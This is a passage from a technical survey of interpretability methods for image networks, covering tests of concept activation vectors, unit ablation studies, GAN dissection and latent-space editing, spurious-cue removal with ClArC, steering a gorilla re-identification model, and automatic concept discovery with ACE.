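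Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They showed 50 crowd workers maps made with two methods from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker looked at four pictures at a time from the same network and rated how important the object and the caption were to that network. The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

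So people couldn't work out the answer from these maps. The maps may still have been accurate, since it is hard to compare a thin outline around some letters with a whole cab. No workers saw TCAV scores instead, so the study doesn't measure how much better people would do with TCAV.

### Dogs pasted into bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used objects instead of captions and a numerical comparison instead of a graph. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 pictures made by pasting ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each pair. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

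Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose from 94% to 96%. Objects must therefore matter more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim measured how much more importance each method gives to objects in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV had the largest difference of the methods they tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM, a saliency method that works on the last convolutional layer.

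Yang and Kim also trained ten scene-classification networks, varying how informative a dog was. In the first network's training data, every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did, so the dog was enough to identify the scene. Dogs appeared in two kinds of scene for the second network, and so on up to all ten, where a dog gave no information about the scene. They measured how much each network relied on the dog by removing it from the bamboo forests and recording the loss of accuracy. TCAV scores followed this loss more closely than any of the saliency methods did.

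However, the effect of removing the dog shrank abruptly as dogs appeared in more kinds of scene. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in at most six kinds, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. A method can follow this pattern fairly well even if it only separates the networks that use the dog from those that don't.

BAM also tests TCAV under favourable conditions. The concept pictures for "dog" were 100 of the same pasted pictures, and the contrast pictures were 100 scenes without an object, so the two sets differed almost only in the concept. Because the measure is a difference between two networks, overrating dogs equally in both doesn't lower a method's score. BAM's two other measures compare the importance of a region in single pictures. Yang and Kim couldn't apply them to TCAV because it produces one score for a whole class.

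### Drawn shapes and disagreement between layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, object that with real photographs it is still hard to know exactly how each concept relates to each class, so they drew their own pictures. Each picture in their dataset, Elements, contains several shapes with a chosen colour, brightness, size, texture and position. One class might be "striped triangles". The same shape must be both striped and a triangle, so the network can't recognise the class by finding stripes on one shape and a triangle elsewhere. If its accuracy is high, it must be using both concepts.

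Nicolson and colleagues first tested whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can mean the same thing to the network. Let f be the function that turns the activations a of the earlier layer into those of the later one, and let v₁ and v₂ be the two CAVs. The CAVs are equivalent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every a

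A single ReLU can break this. If a step of 1 takes a unit from 2 to 3, its output after ReLU rises by 1, but if the step takes it from −2 to −1, the output stays at 0. No fixed v₂ matches both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f is linear, apart from a constant and a part that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which a trained network is very unlikely to have. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for stripes in neighbouring layers were closer to equivalent than random vectors were, but even an optimised v₂ left an error.

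How often the layers' TCAV scores point in opposite directions matters more to most users than exact equivalence does. Nicolson and colleagues take the share of layers in which a concept scores higher than CAVs from random pictures do, and convert it to a number that is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most concepts therefore had the same sign in most layers, but 23% of the results on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, where 0.5 means that one layer in four disagreed with the rest.

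In one of the contradictions, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in another. A cross is not evidence for a red square, so the positive score is wrong, even though CAVs for shapes recognised their concept with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating CAVs in several layers, which exposes a contradiction but doesn't resolve it. Aslam and colleagues later calculated CAVs using the difference of means, and report that this makes the scores more consistent among the layers of a network's final block, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

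### Concepts that come together

Nicolson and colleagues made three versions of Elements to test how correlations between concepts affect their CAVs. In the first, all combinations of colour and shape are equally common. In the second, only triangles can be red, though they can have other colours too. In the third, every triangle is red and every red shape is a triangle. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose from one version to the next, and in the third they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

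The vectors for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosine similarity. Moving an activation towards "red" then also moves it away from "blue" and "green", so a TCAV score for red partly measures the effect of removing other colours.

In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for striped triangles, as they should. In the second, "red" also had a high score. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour. But this shows only that the network doesn't need red. Every red shape in its training data was a triangle, so it could have used red as additional evidence without making a mistake. Testing it on pictures of striped red squares would show whether it uses red, because if it does, it should sometimes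 misclassify them as striped triangles.

They advise users to compare the cosines between CAVs with the relationships they expect, and to remember that a high score may be due to a correlated concept. Schnoor and colleagues' within-species comparison for birds goes further by removing the correlation with species from the CAV itself. But it requires labels for whatever the concept is correlated with, and users often don't know what that is.

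### Where the concept is in the picture

A CAV for a flattened layer can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues show this by splitting the CAV into one part per position and calculating the length of each part. When the concept pictures had stripes only on the left, the parts on the left were long and those on the right were close to zero.

TCAV correctly recovered a planted dependence on position in a network trained on the class "striped triangles on the left". The test used separate CAVs for each side of the image. "Striped" and "triangle" had high scores on the left, but their scores on the right often didn't differ from those of random CAVs.

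They recommend plotting these lengths for users who want a CAV that doesn't depend on position. They also tried flipping the concept pictures at random. On skin photographs with dark borders, flipping made the CAVs more accurate, but the CAVs still gave most weight to one side.

### The same concept from two collections

A method should also give the same answer when two people apply it to the same network using their own pictures of the same concept. Testing this requires no planted feature. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* on a scene classifier, using ADE20k and Pascal, two parts of Broden.

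They trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The classifiers were good, with an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it. But the average cosine between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1. Two random directions in that layer, which has 512 units, typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. The two CAVs for "rock" were nearly perpendicular.

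Network dissection had the same problem. Of 123 units that matched a concept in both ADE20k and Pascal, around half got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Polysemantic units explain only a few of these cases.

The difference probably comes from what else the pictures show. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close-ups of a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Adding a few random pictures to the concept set matters less than changing its source. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which extends TCAV to single pictures, reports that such additions hardly change its results for stripes and steeples.

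The high AUCs don't help us choose between the two CAVs, as an example from *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows. The paper trains a classifier for "horse", collects pictures without horses that the classifier mistakes for horses, and trains a second classifier with these as the concept pictures. When both are tested on the same new pictures, the second classifier finds horses about as accurately as the first.

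Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining the network's last layer on the new pictures to imitate its original predictions. The retrained layer reproduced 76% of the predictions on ADE20k and 64% on Pascal, so neither collection is close to the training data. They admit that the advice is hard to follow because so few labelled collections exist. Generated pictures could fill the gap. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares the directions and explanations they produce with those from real pictures, and identifies complex concepts and image artefacts as weak points.

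### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then uses it to recognise the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this order, because bathtubs seem harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the activations of a ResNet-18 and measured them by average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept get higher scores than pictures without it. They adjusted this measure to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as parts and colours and 65.9% for species.

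Interpretable basis decomposition explained "bathroom" with five main concepts, all of them harder than the class itself. The bathroom class scored 43%, while toilet scored 40%, shower 19% and bathtub 11%.

Part of this gap comes from unequal training. The classes were recognised by a network trained specifically for that task, while the concepts had only a linear classifier trained on fixed activations, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. A network could represent bathtubs more clearly than such a classifier can detect. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust these concept directions, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use bathtubs.

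Ramaswamy and colleagues propose using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They didn't test whether leaving out the harder concepts makes explanations more accurate.

### Retraining from another random start

Two networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights usually have similar accuracy. An explanation meant to describe what networks learn from this data should be similar for both.

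Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, tested this together with known answers, using natural concepts instead of captions or drawn shapes. Dermatologists look for seven signs of melanoma, such as an irregular network of pigment or visible blood vessels. For four of these signs, Rahman and colleagues paired skin photographs that differed strongly in that sign but hardly at all in the other six. They trained four networks per sign to tell the two photographs in each pair apart. A network that does this well should be using that sign.

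TCAV passed if it ranked the right sign first, with a significant score, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50s but for none of the four vision transformers. Two other methods passed for all 16 networks. One generates pictures in which a sign gradually gets stronger and records how the network's output changes. The other fits the network's output as a weighted sum of the measured signs and average colour.

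Rahman and colleagues also compared how each method ranks the seven signs for different networks. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

| Method | Right sign found | Same architecture, new random start | Different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Generated pictures | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Weighted sum of signs | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

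With TCAV, retraining changed the order of the signs considerably. The orders from the other two methods did not change this much, so most of the instability seems to come from TCAV rather than from real differences in which signs the retrained networks use.

As a further check, Rahman and colleagues trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of what was typical for real melanoma classifiers, probably because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. The other two methods also gave this network sizeable effects, at 45% to 47%, once Rahman and colleagues allowed for how little its output varied.

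In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) found that even the direction of a concept's effect can change when a network is retrained. They trained a network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms, and tested three concepts, such as irregular timing of the beats, in three layers each. In three of the nine combinations of concept and layer, all the significant effects had the same direction. In four, different networks gave significant effects in opposite directions, and the other two were inconclusive.

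 In those two, the networks that disagreed with the rest had effects too weak to be significant.

Each result rested on 200 CAVs with fresh samples of recordings, so a significance test within one network doesn't protect against such reversals between networks. Jennah and colleagues also rebuilt the CAVs from recordings without atrial fibrillation, so that a concept couldn't stand in for the diagnosis, but this didn't prevent the reversals either. In the last layer they tested, closeness to a change of rhythm still had a clear negative effect in the first network, but a significant positive effect in two of the other four. They recommend repeating the analysis on retrained networks, and point out that five networks on one set of recordings can't show how common such reversals are.

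All these tests assume that nobody is trying to influence the outcome, but people can also manipulate concept scores deliberately.

### From planted concepts to natural ones

Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct results on real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too. By this reasoning, users should give more weight to the failures on Elements than to the successes on captions and pasted dogs.

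Natural concepts are usually harder to separate than planted ones. Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to a melanoma classifier, where CAVs for medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast pictures were random. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when the contrast pictures lacked the sign, but CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then among the most similar. Many of the TCAV scores still looked convincing because they agreed across layers and irregular signs raised the melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of CAVs gave meaningful scores for the medical signs.

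Natural pictures also make the right answer hard to know. Aslam and colleagues use CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which 99.35% of blonde people wear no necktie, so they expect "necktie" to have a low score for blonde hair. But a network may not have learned this correlation from the data.

Rahman and colleagues had a related problem with their first test with a known answer. They trained a network to separate pictures with high and low labels for a blue-white veil over the lesion. Hardly any pictures had a veil, and the two groups differed much more in their blood vessels. TCAV still identified the veil and passed the test, because its concept pictures came from the same labels as the network's training data.

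The matched pairs in their later test solved this problem by removing most of the correlation between the signs. An ordinary melanoma classifier learns from pictures in which the signs do occur together, so TCAV will probably succeed less often with such classifiers than it did with the ResNet-50s, where it succeeded with 11 of 12.

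## Removing, adding and steering directions

The TCAV score measures only how a tiny change in the activations affects the output, and labels and probes don't measure the output at all. An intervention makes a larger change. The researcher alters some activations in a trained network, runs the later layers on the altered values, and compares the new output with the original.

Removing a unit usually means setting it to zero. Removing a direction v means subtracting the part of the activation vector a that lies along it, and steering means adding a multiple of v:

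removal: a′ = a − (a · v)v

steering: a′ = a + αv

Removing or adding a direction can push activations outside their normal range. In a toy layer with three units, the direction for "striped" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing it from the activation for a zebra flank, (0, 3, 4), leaves (0, 0, 0), but removing it from the activation for a tree trunk, (0, 5, 0), leaves (0, 3.2, −2.4). Unit 3 can't be negative after a ReLU, so the later layers get an input they never got in training. If the network no longer recognises the tree, the cause may be this unfamiliar input rather than the loss of "striped".

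An intervention can also have no effect because other units compensate. Suppose that units 1 and 2 both detect beds and a later layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − unit 1 − unit 2). In a bedroom both units are 1, so the result is 1. Setting either unit to zero still gives 1, so each unit looks useless when tested alone, but setting both to zero gives 0.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network needs most. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each unit they calculated

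selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose.

Selectivity hardly predicted the damage. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where less selective units were more important. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that the result might not hold for units selective for features such as textures or parts.

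They set units to zero because fixing a unit in a CIFAR-10 network at its average activation reduced accuracy more. After a ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, while a constant small positive value may be rare, so the later layers probably received zero more often.

### Small averages and large losses

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but looked at each class separately. One unit in the last convolutional layer of a scene-classifying AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing just that unit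 lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

Much of the disagreement arises because overall accuracy is an average over all classes. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test pictures, so a 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that helps with only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, even if the network then gets every picture of that class wrong. Removing a unit that helps a little with every class can lower it far more, so ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy tends to put unselective units first. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for overall accuracy in their own networks as Morcos and colleagues had. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most.

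Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, since a 23-point loss in one of ten classes would still lower the average by 2.3 points. The networks also differed. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks and found that it made units less selective. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing a single unit did less damage to any one class.

Some large losses will appear by chance when picking the worst-hit of 365 classes, with 200 test pictures each. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the rotation test for network dissection, and set single coordinates of the rotated layer to zero. The largest class losses were smaller than those from removing real units, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the damage. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more than removing a random direction,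 but the difference was tiny.

They also tested whether a unit's label helps predict its function. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict which scene class removing a unit would harm most, based on how well the unit matched each labelled concept. The classifier was right for 39% of the units in two other AlexNets. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but it was still wrong for most units.

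### Twenty units for a ski resort

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from the 512 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a class on training pictures, then measured the effect of removing groups on separate pictures. For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

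| Units set to zero | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 points.

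The last row of the table makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary ablation. If the network had failed only because of abnormal activations, zeroing 492 units should have harmed the recognition of ski resorts more than zeroing 20, but it did much less harm. The 20 units aren't exclusive to ski resorts, though. Losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by 0.27 points, but it fell by 0.7, so other classes must have suffered as well.

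### Whether networks need selective units

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to rely on its units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can't show whether the network had to develop selective units, and that the results can be misleading when other units carry the same information.

Dropout can produce such copies. Morcos and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits with dropout, randomly switching off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units. The trained networks lost little training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share switched off during training. A network can achieve this by copying information into just enough other units. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on a convolutional layer, no single unit in that layer remained very important to any class, and network dissection found far fewer interpretable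 units there.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks didn't need selective units to perform well, and that in some cases selectivity made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs. These results are compatible with the ski resort experiment, because a network that has a snow unit can depend on it even if another network could have learned to recognise ski resorts without one.

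### Arithmetic with pictures

Intervening on an image generator changes a picture, so one can see what else changed besides the intended concept, whereas intervening on a classifier visibly changes only a score. Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. It is trained to produce pictures that a second network, which is trained to separate generated pictures from real ones, classifies as real.

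Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced DCGAN, a GAN whose latent vectors have 100 numbers. They applied to faces the kind of arithmetic that relates "king" to "queen" in word vectors. They took the latent vector of a man with glasses, subtracted that of a man without glasses and added that of a woman without glasses. From the resulting vector, the GAN generated a woman with glasses (described in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders*, 2021). The results were unstable with one example of each kind. Averaging the latent vectors of three examples made the results consistent, presumably because it cancelled some of the accidental differences between faces.

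They also removed windows from generated bedrooms. They drew boxes around 52 windows and trained a logistic regression to tell activations inside the boxes from activations elsewhere. They then switched off the 200 units with positive weights. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. The evidence for both experiments is example pictures, with no success rate and no comparison with removing 200 random units.

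### One edit, step by step

Vector arithmetic also works with a network that was never trained to draw. Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, edited photographs using VGG-19, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet. Their method adds glasses to a face in four steps, shown here with two activations instead of the very long vecters of the real network:

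1. Collect 100 photographs of faces with glasses and 100 without, all as similar as possible to the face to be edited.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and average their activations. If the averages are (5, 2) with glasses and (1, 2) without, the difference w is (4, 0).
3. Run the face itself through the classifier and add a multiple of w. If its activations are (1, 3) and the multiple is 1, the target is (1, 3) + (4, 0) = (5, 3).
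4. Find a picture that has these activations, by adjusting pixels with gradient descent until its activations come close to (5, 3). A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels keeps the picture smooth.

The vector w is a difference of means, so if the people with glasses are also older than those without, the edit will also age the face. Upchurch and colleagues warn of this, which is why step 1 uses similar photographs. The faces must also line up, with eyes and mouths in the same places.

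"Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes" compared its edits with those of AEGAN, a generative network that also edits faces by vector arithmetic. For 38 faces and six attributes, 136 crowd workers chose the picture that showed the attribute better while keeping the person's identity. The workers preferred the paper's simpler method by 12 to 1 overall, by 38 to 1 for glasses and by 4.6 to 1 for ageing. These ratios don't give the share of edits that succeeded.

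The experiment is good evidence that adding w makes VGG-19's activations represent glasses, and not just something correlated with them. It doesn't provide evidence that VGG-19 uses glasses to classify anything, because the edit doesn't use its class scores. Step 4 can also hide failures. If no picture has the activations (5, 3), the search returns the picture with the closest activations it can find, which may look fine even though the target was far from any real activation.

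An autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short vector and rebuilds it, makes the search unnecessary. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016), adding a smile vector to the vector of an unsmiling man made him smile, and adding a larger multiple made the smile more obvious. Subtracting it from a smiling woman's vector removed her smile.

### Trees, doors and faulty units

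Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, worked with single units inside the generator. They first matched units to objects in the generated pictures, using network dissection with masks from a segmentation model. To find out whether these units make the generator draw the objects, they then forced sets of units off and on. Their measure of a set's causal effect is

effect = (amount of the object with the units on) − (amount with the units off)

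averaged over pictures and positions. Off means zero, and on means the average activation found where the object is present. There are far too many possible sets of 20 among 512 units to try them all, so they gave every unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and optimised all the strengths at once. Units chosen in this way removed more trees than the units that matched trees best.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must contribute to trees. In a kitchen generator, they similarly found pictures with large windows in which the main window unit hadn't fired.

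How well removal works depends on the object and the scene. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspect the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what makes a scene a conference room or a bedroom.

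Switching on 20 door units added a door to a building in a size and style that suited it. This worked especially well where there was already a window. The same units did almost nothing in the sky or on a tree, and when Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers, they found a smaller effect near trees and sky than on buildings. A unit's effect therefore depends on its surroundings, so an average over all positions would understate the door units' effect on buildings.

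Their best-controlled result concerns units that cause visual faults. They looked at the pictures that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units that seemed responsible for distorted patches. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the generated pictures are more realistic.

| Intervention | Distance from real pictures | Workers preferring the altered picture |
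|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 faulty units switched off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units switched off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Removing random units had no measurable effect, so the improvement depended on which units were removed. The distance was calculated on pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain for an average picture is probably smaller.

### Directions in the latent space

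A GAN computes the whole image from its latent vector, so moving that vector in almost any direction changes the image. Finding a direction that changes only one attribute is harder.

InterFaceGAN, the method in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), uses labels to find such directions. A scoring function rates generated faces for an attribute such as age, and the method assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates the two sides of the attribute, for example young and old. The edit moves the latent vector along the boundary's normal. A CAV is also the normal of a classifier's boundary, but in activation space. InterFaceGAN treats the attribute's score as proportional to the distance from the boundary, so doubling the step should double the change in the score.

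*GANSpace* (2020) finds directions first, and a person names them afterwards. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. For the generator StyleGAN, it applies PCA to the intermediate vectors that the network computes from many random latent vectors. For BigGAN, another generator, it has to apply PCA to a layer's activations and then map the directions back to the latent vector by linear regression, as *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains. Moving along a direction in only some of the layers gives finer control.

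A direction of large variation needn't correspond to one concept. If older faces in the training pictures wear glasses more often, a single direction may change both age and glasses. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace produces many high-quality edits, but they can be "highly entangled", meaning one edit changes several attributes. They separated the attributes better with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

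Some directions aren't useful. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) shows one that turns every picture into the same fixed picture. The paper's method learns directions together with a second network, which predicts from the pictures before and after a step which direction was used and how far the step went. Requiring the network to predict the distance rules out such collapses.

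### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

Classifiers often rely on cues that happen to accompany a class, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. If the cue has a direction, removing that direction should correct the classifier. A family of methods called ClArC (class artifact compensation) does this with CAVs. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe three versions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Projective ClArC suppresses the cue's component in each picture's activations, augmentative ClArC adds it, and right-reason ClArC trains the network further with a penalty on sensitivity to the cue. Pahde and colleagues used such a penalty to correct for timestamps on skin photographs. In VGG16, it worked far better when the direction was the difference of means than when it came from an SVM.

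The earlier example with stripes and brightness shows why the choice of direction matters. Adding stripes raises unit 1 by 1, while brightness raises both units equally. A bright plain picture has the activations (3, 3) and a bright striped one has (4, 3). Suppose the class score equals unit 1's activation, so stripes raise it by 1, and we want to remove stripes as a cue.

The classifier's direction is (0.71, −0.71). Removing it turns (4, 3) into (3.5, 3.5) and leaves (3, 3) unchanged, so stripes still raise the score by 0.5. The dark pictures now lie at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). All four points are therefore on one line, with plain and striped pictures alternating, and a new linear probe could not separate the two kinds. Someone who checked the correction with a probe would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

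Removing the true direction, (1, 0), sets unit 1 to zero for every picture. Neither stripes nor brightness then affects the score, though the network may have needed brightness. Removing even a perfectly estimated direction can therefore discard useful information.

Delzer and Bender compared projective and right-reason ClArC with three other corrections under difficult but realistic conditions, with few pictures and a cue that almost always accompanies the class, even in the pictures used to tune the methods. The corrections based on explanation methods, which include ClArC, generally did better than the others. The most consistently effective one, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds altered pictures to the training data to break the link between cue and class, rather than removing a direction.

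ClArC also requires labels showing which pictures contain the cue, and labelling by hand is often infeasible. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried labels from an automated tool that groups pictures by their saliency maps, but it worked poorly for complex features and for very rare combinations of cue and class. Pictures with these rare combinations, such as a healthy patient with the marker, are needed to check whether a correction works. Having only a few of them made the choice of the correction's settings unreliable.

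### Steering a model that recognises gorillas

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, steered a vision transformer that has no output classes. The model, DINOv3 further trained on photographs of wild gorillas, maps each picture to a vector, with pictures of the same animal close together. Nobody trained it to recognise an animal's sex, but a linear probe could predict sex from its activations with an AUC of 0.91 on unseen gorillas. A probe on the original DINOv3 did about equally well.

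To test whether the model uses the direction, they added a multiple of it to every patch's vector in layer 9 and ran the remaining layers. They then found the five nearest pictures in a collection of unaltered ones and took the most common gorilla among them as the answer. Pictures of the same gorilla lie so close together that steering would never have changed this answer. They therefore had to leave out pictures of the original gorilla, so the test measures which other gorilla looks most similar.

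At a strength of 16, steering switched the match from an animal of the same sex to one of the opposite sex for 24% of the pictures, compared with less than 4% for random directions. This is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than the probe's accuracy is, though for most pictures the match didn't change sex. The result also doesn't show that sex decides which individual the model recognises when the right gorilla is in the collection. Removing the direction and measuring how many gorillas the model then confuses would test that more directly.

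The random-direction control is also less strict than it looks, because activations tend to vary a lot in some directions and very little in most, and a random direction is mostly made up of the latter. A direction for something else that varies between the photographs, such as lighting, would be a stricter control. The sex direction may also include body size or other traits that differ between male and female gorillas. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the probe often relied partly on the infant.

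Nolting and colleagues checked for abnormal results by measuring how far each steered picture's final vector lay from the nearest unaltered one. They counted a steered picture as degraded if this distance was larger than it was for 99% of normal pictures. At a steering strength of 16, less than 1% of the steered pictures counted as degraded, no more than expected without steering. At 64, nearly all of them did, so the even larger number of switches at that strength means little. The check covers only the final vector, so activations in earlier layers could still be unusual.

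They chose logistic regression for steering because it classified sex far better than the difference of means, which had an AUC of 0.77. But Pahde and colleagues' experiments with inserted concepts showed that a better classifier doesn't necessarily give a better steering direction.

The age probe, with an AUC of 0.89, was almost as accurate as the sex probe, but steering age hardly worked. Matches switched to the other age group in substantial numbers only at steering strengths that had already degraded many final vectors. Nolting and colleagues found that animals of the same age group form tighter clusters, so a step that leaves one cluster often ends up far from any normal picture. The model may still use age, but these interventions can't separate that use from the damage they cause.

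## Finding directions without concept labels

Network dissection and TCAV can only find concepts that someone thought to label. If a network recognises police vans partly by the lettering on their sides, a researcher using TCAV will discover this only if they already suspect it and have collected pictures of lettering. Other methods first look for recurring patterns in the activations, and people then decide what each pattern stands for, as they do with the directions GANSpace finds in image generators.

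### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which collects the concept pictures for TCAV automatically. It explains one class at a time:

1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into segments of similar pixels. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get whole objects, parts and textures.
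2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in one layer.
3. Group the activation vectors with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the average of its vectors until the groups settle. Discard segments that lie far from their centre.
4. Treat the segments in each group as pictures of one concept and calculate its TCAV score for the class.

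Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. For police vans, the "police" lettering was important but the asphalt under the van wasn't. For basketballs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training pictures of basketballs and found a jersey in 48 of them, so jerseys were a useful cue for this class.

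People found the groups coherent. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six pictures, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less on how to describe the concepts, and on average 56% used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it.

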